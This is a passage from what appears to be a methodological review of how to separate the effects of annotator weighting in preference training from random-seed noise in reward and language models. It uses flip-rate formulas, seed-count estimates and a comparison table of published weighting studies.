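A better test trains several seeds under each weighting and measures two flip rates, one between models with different weightings and one between models that differ only by seed. Take a single pair of responses, $y$ and $y'$. Let $a$ be the chance, over seeds, that a model trained under weighting A prefers $y$, and $b$ the same chance under weighting B. One model of each kind will disagree with probability $a(1-b) + b(1-a)$. Two models trained under A will disagree with probability $2a(1-a)$, and two trained under B with probability $2b(1-b)$. Subtracting the average of these last two from the first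 gives

$$a(1-b) + b(1-a) - \big[a(1-a) + b(1-b)\big] = a^2 - 2ab + b^2 = (a-b)^2$$

If models trained with weighting A prefer $y$ 70% of the time and models trained with weighting B prefer it 50% of the time, the flip rate is 50% between weightings and averages 46% between seeds of the same weighting. The difference is 0.04, which is the square of the 0.2 gap between the two preference rates. Over a whole test set, the difference between the two flip rates is the mean of this squared gap.

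Suppose the flip rate in a hypothetical experiment is 15% between weightings and 12% between seeds. The remainder is 3 points, and the square root of 0.03 is about 0.17, so the typical (root-mean-square) change in a model's chance of preferring a response is about 17 percentage points. The remainder would also be 3 points if every pair moved by 0.17, if 12% of pairs moved by 0.5 and the rest stayed put, or if 3% of pairs reversed completely and the rest stayed put. Anyone reporting the remainder should therefore also look at which pairs moved.

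Models trained under the two weightings should use different seeds. Models that share a seed may see their data in the same order and so make some of the same chance errors. This would lower the flip rate between weightings and make the subtraction remove too much. With few runs, the estimated remainder can even be negative.

Three runs per weighting are too few to show that a remainder is real. One check is to shuffle the weighting labels across runs and see how often a random split gives a remainder at least as large as the true one. There are only 10 ways to split six runs into two groups of three, so even the largest remainder would turn up by chance one time in ten. With four runs per weighting there are 35 ways, which brings that chance below 3%.

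The same formula can also account for recruitment noise if each run uses its own seed and its own sample of annotators, drawn with replacement. The flip rate within a weighting would then include changes caused by having different annotators, and the remainder would measure the changes due to the weights.

### Reward models that differ only by seed

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models and found that they performed about equally well on data like their training data but diverged on other data. Models with different pretraining seeds agreed much less than models that shared one. A study of annotator weights would normally rerun only the preference training, so it would underestimate how much reward models can vary. A test on held-out pairs may also miss preference flips on the answers a language model gives after policy training has moved it away from the original responses.

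*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trains ten reward models on the same data in different random orders. For each pair of responses, it calculates the mean and standard deviation of the reward difference across the ten models. The standard deviation was modest for most pairs but much larger for some. In one example, the models scored the annotator's chosen response 5.86 points lower than the rejected one on average, with a standard deviation of 0.75. Retraining with another data order is unlikely to reverse that preference, because the average difference is almost eight standard deviations from zero.

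By contrast, if a pair had an average reward difference of zero and the same standard deviation of 0.75, each model would be equally likely to prefer either response, and two seeds would disagree half the time. If new annotator weights then raised support for one response from 50% to 52.5%, the average difference would move to 0.1, but the chance of preferring that response would rise only to about 55%. Reweighting and reseeding both mostly change preferences on near-ties, so a raw flip rate can't separate their effects.

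*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, each with only 2,048 trainable parameters. The reward differences between responses still varied substantially across models, so different baselines don't explain the disagreement. None of these three studies reports a flip rate between seeds on PRISM.

### How much do language models vary?

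Seed noise in finished language models can be large. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured how often models gave harmful answers after further training on ordinary instructions, using five seeds for each model and dataset. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed. This 0.09 gap is more than twice the 0.035 toxicity gap between models trained on women's and men's ratings, although the two scores come from different tests.

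Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes before they measured seed noise. When they trained one recipe three times, changing only the seed, the scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had been studying.

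The reported sampling error of the 1,000-question test is ±3.4 points, and the training noise is described as roughly twice as large. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation across seeds, 4.4 points, is about two and a half times that. But three runs give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, the true value could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. They probably aren't, since two runs scored about the same while the third did very badly on logic questions and often ignored the requested answer format.

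However, all three models reasoned in Greek almost every time, so the same training run can be noisy on one measure and stable on another. A team studying annotator weights therefore needs to know the seed noise of its own measure and can't rely on a figure from someone else's benchmark.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also give a formula for the number of seeds needed per condition:

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

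Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across seeds and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect. The formula gives the number of seeds per condition needed for a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. With their noise, a 6.3-point difference needs about 11 seeds per condition and a 3.2-point difference about 40, and they could not run that many in either case.

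In a November 2026 experiment on Romanized Nepali, seed noise was roughly one to two times the sampling noise. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reports that seed variation is "of the same size" as test-set variation, but it compares the standard deviation across seeds (0.62 to 0.97 points on a measure of overlap with reference text) with the full width of a 95% interval (1.7 to 2.0 points). That width implies a standard error of only about 0.4 to 0.5 points. One of the Nepali training runs also diverged, much like the failed Greek run.

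Few studies have checked whether a model's biases, as opposed to its accuracy, survive a change of seed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) proposes training three seeds and taking the direction of bias that most of them show. A majority of three would have hidden the failed Greek run, but it can still go in either direction when the preference is nearly tied.

### Eleven mixtures of two groups' opinions

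The closest thing to a reweighting study with repeated seeds is *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, October 2026). It uses poll questions from OpinionQA on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. Across eleven training sets, the share of examples giving the first group's answer rises from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, which resembles moving annotator weight from one group to the other.

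Three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were trained on each mixture. Every model started with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example answers. Some then went through DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO rewards the better answers among several that the model itself produces. The agreement score is the share that match the first group among a model's answers that match either group.

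A Llama model's agreement with Democrats rose from 0.24 to 0.75 when the Democratic share of the mixture used in its last training stage, DPO, increased from 40% to 60%. The models exaggerated the imbalance in their training data, as the formula for policy training predicts when rewards have a strong influence.

To measure seed noise, Liu, Xu and colleagues repeated all the training on the party questions with two more seeds. The table gives the standard deviation of the agreement score across the three seeds, combined over the eleven mixtures.

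| Training stages | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| SFT, DPO | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| SFT, GRPO | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

The jump from 0.24 to 0.75 is much larger than all of these. But the combined figures don't show which mixtures are noisiest. The paper also reports the noise for just the eight mixtures other than 0%, 50% and 100%. For Llama with SFT, GRPO and DPO, this is 0.020, compared with 0.056 for all eleven. The three omitted mixtures must therefore have varied by about 0.10 on average. If the 0% and 100% mixtures hardly varied, which seems likely, the standard deviation at 50% was about 0.18. The same arithmetic gives up to about 0.06 at 50% for Llama with SFT and DPO. A small change of weight could decide the outcome when the training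 set is evenly divided, but that is also when a new seed seems most likely to change it.

Real annotator weights would also produce much smaller shifts than this experiment did. Here, all the Democratic examples have one answer and all the Republican examples have another, so the groups are 100 points apart. If two groups differ by 10 points, moving 20 points of weight between them moves support by only 2 points. At the Llama model's rate of change, that would move the agreement score by about 0.05. With a seed standard deviation of 0.06, detecting that reliably would take roughly 30 seeds per weighting, according to the formula from the Greek study. This is a rough calculation, because real preference data may not follow the same curve.

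These results also come from reworded versions of the training questions. On questions that training did not cover, the average gap between pairs of models tuned toward opposite groups was 29 points instead of 63. Those questions are closer to what users would ask a chatbot trained on PRISM, but the seed noise on them is unknown.

When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, the agreement score usually moved the opposite way as the mixture changed. The models had apparently learned to prefer high or low option numbers along with the opinions. Extra seeds would probably not have exposed this error, because each rerun would use the same numbered options and probably produce the same preference.

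### Repeated seeds on PRISM

Oh and colleagues' study is the closest to a reweighting study on PRISM with repeated seeds. They trained models with three seeds for each of seven countries, with and without weighting the preference pairs. Their weights discount disagreements with the starting model, so an annotator who often disagrees with it loses influence.

Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 61.1%. The weights had a clearer effect on pairs the starting model had got wrong. The weighted model got fewer of these right in all seven countries, with drops ranging from about 3 points in Israel to 14 in Mexico. It also kept more of the starting model's correct choices in all seven. Each country has its own annotators, so if the weights had no effect, a drop in all seven would happen less than one time in a hundred.

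These averages imply that models trained with and without the weights preferred different responses on at least 7% of test pairs on average, with the minimum ranging from about 2% in Israel to nearly 10% in Mexico. The true flip rate is probably higher, because flips in opposite directions cancel in an average. The paper doesn't report how often models trained with the same weights but different random seeds prefer different responses, so the subtraction described above isn't possible.

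The other repeated experiment is Raj's relabeling of PRISM pairs. The confidence interval over seven seeds implies that the accuracy gain varied by only about 1 point from seed to seed, so seed noise is unlikely to explain the gain, even for the model that Raj trained with a single seed. But the gain probably came from cleaner labels, so it isn't evidence about annotator weights.

### The weighting studies side by side

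| Study and comparison | Shift reported | Noise covered | Noise not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sana and colleagues: sortition against unweighted training | Wins 52.0% (Soft Panel) and 61.8% (Hard Panel) | Questions; repeat rankings by one judge | Seeds; recruitment; the draw of the panel; other judges |
| Ali and colleagues: one demographic group against another | 0.035 to 0.049 on a 0–1 scale | Questions; most seed noise, through seven models | Recruitment; other judges |
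| Oh and colleagues: country training with and without weights | 18% against 27% correct on pairs the starting model got wrong | Three seeds; seven separate sets of annotators | Seed flip rate; few test annotators per country |
| Ghafouri and colleagues: dropping the less consistent half | 11.3% of harm labels | Repeated draws of five annotators | Recruitment; random halves as a control; no trained model |
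| Ali and colleagues: all ratings against majority vote | 0.084 less toxicity | Questions; most seed noise, through seven models | Recruitment; other judges |
| Raj: relabeled against original pairs | 12.9 points of accuracy | Seven seeds | Recruitment; a control for cleaner labels |
| Liu, Xu and colleagues: 40% against 60% Democratic examples | Agreement score of 0.24 against 0.75 | Three seeds | Real annotators; seed noise on new questions |

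### Which shifts are larger than the noise?

The shifts in the mixture experiment and the gains from relabeling clearly exceed seed noise. The effect of Oh and colleagues' weights very probably does too, because it has the same direction in seven countries. Hard Panel's lead over unweighted training was similar in separate training runs at three model sizes, so it is not mostly seed noise, though its cause remains in doubt.

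The evidence that the demographic gaps exceed training noise is mixed. Ali and colleagues trained seven models for each group and combined the results with a method that widens the margin of error when the models disagree. Because each model had its own training run, that margin includes most of the seed noise. The gap between women and men is 0.035, and its p-value implies a standard error of about 0.011. If every model varied as much as the worst case in the harmfulness experiment, the standard error would be nearer 0.02 and the gap would no longer be significant, but that seems too pessimistic for an average model.

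Recruitment noise is the larger worry, because all seven models learned from the same people. One way to measure it would be to split the women at random into two halves, train a model on each, and repeat this many times. If the gaps between random halves were often as large as 0.035, the difference between women and men would be weak evidence that the two groups' preferences differ. The comparison of all ratings with majority voting is more reliable, since both datasets come from the same annotators and the difference is more than twice as large.

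Soft Panel is the hardest to judge. If its leads over unweighted training at the three model sizes are treated as three runs of the same experiment, and the noise is normally distributed, a lead that consistent would appear by chance about one time in twenty. With only three runs, that is borderline evidence. The shift in harm labels can't be compared with training noise because no one trained a model on the filtered ratings.

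### Why a small shift can still matter

Subtracting the flip rate between seeds from the flip rate between weightings can miss small shifts because this method squares them. Suppose new weights lower the chance of preferring a blunt answer by 5 percentage points on every test pair. The difference in flip rates would be only 0.05 squared, or a quarter of a percentage point, which is too small to notice next to a seed flip rate of 12%. A researcher who counted how often each model preferred the blunt answer would see a drop of 5 points. Studies of annotator weights should report both figures.

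A shift can also be smaller than seed noise and still push every version of a model the same way. Suppose the share of blunt answers varies by 3 percentage points with the seed, and the annotator weights lower it by 1 point. A developer comparing two models would probably miss the difference. But averaged over a hundred retrainings, the random variation would shrink to 0.3 points, while the 1-point shift would remain. If users ask ten million questions that could get a blunt answer, the weights will result in about 100,000 fewer blunt answers, and the annotators who wanted blunt answers will be at a disadvantage in every version.

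The seed matters just as much to people using any one model. They all get the same training run, so if its seed happens to disfavor one group's preferences, every user gets that bias until the next version. A developer can reduce this risk by training reward models with several seeds and averaging their rewards, but averaging won't remove a bias that the annotator weights introduce in every model.
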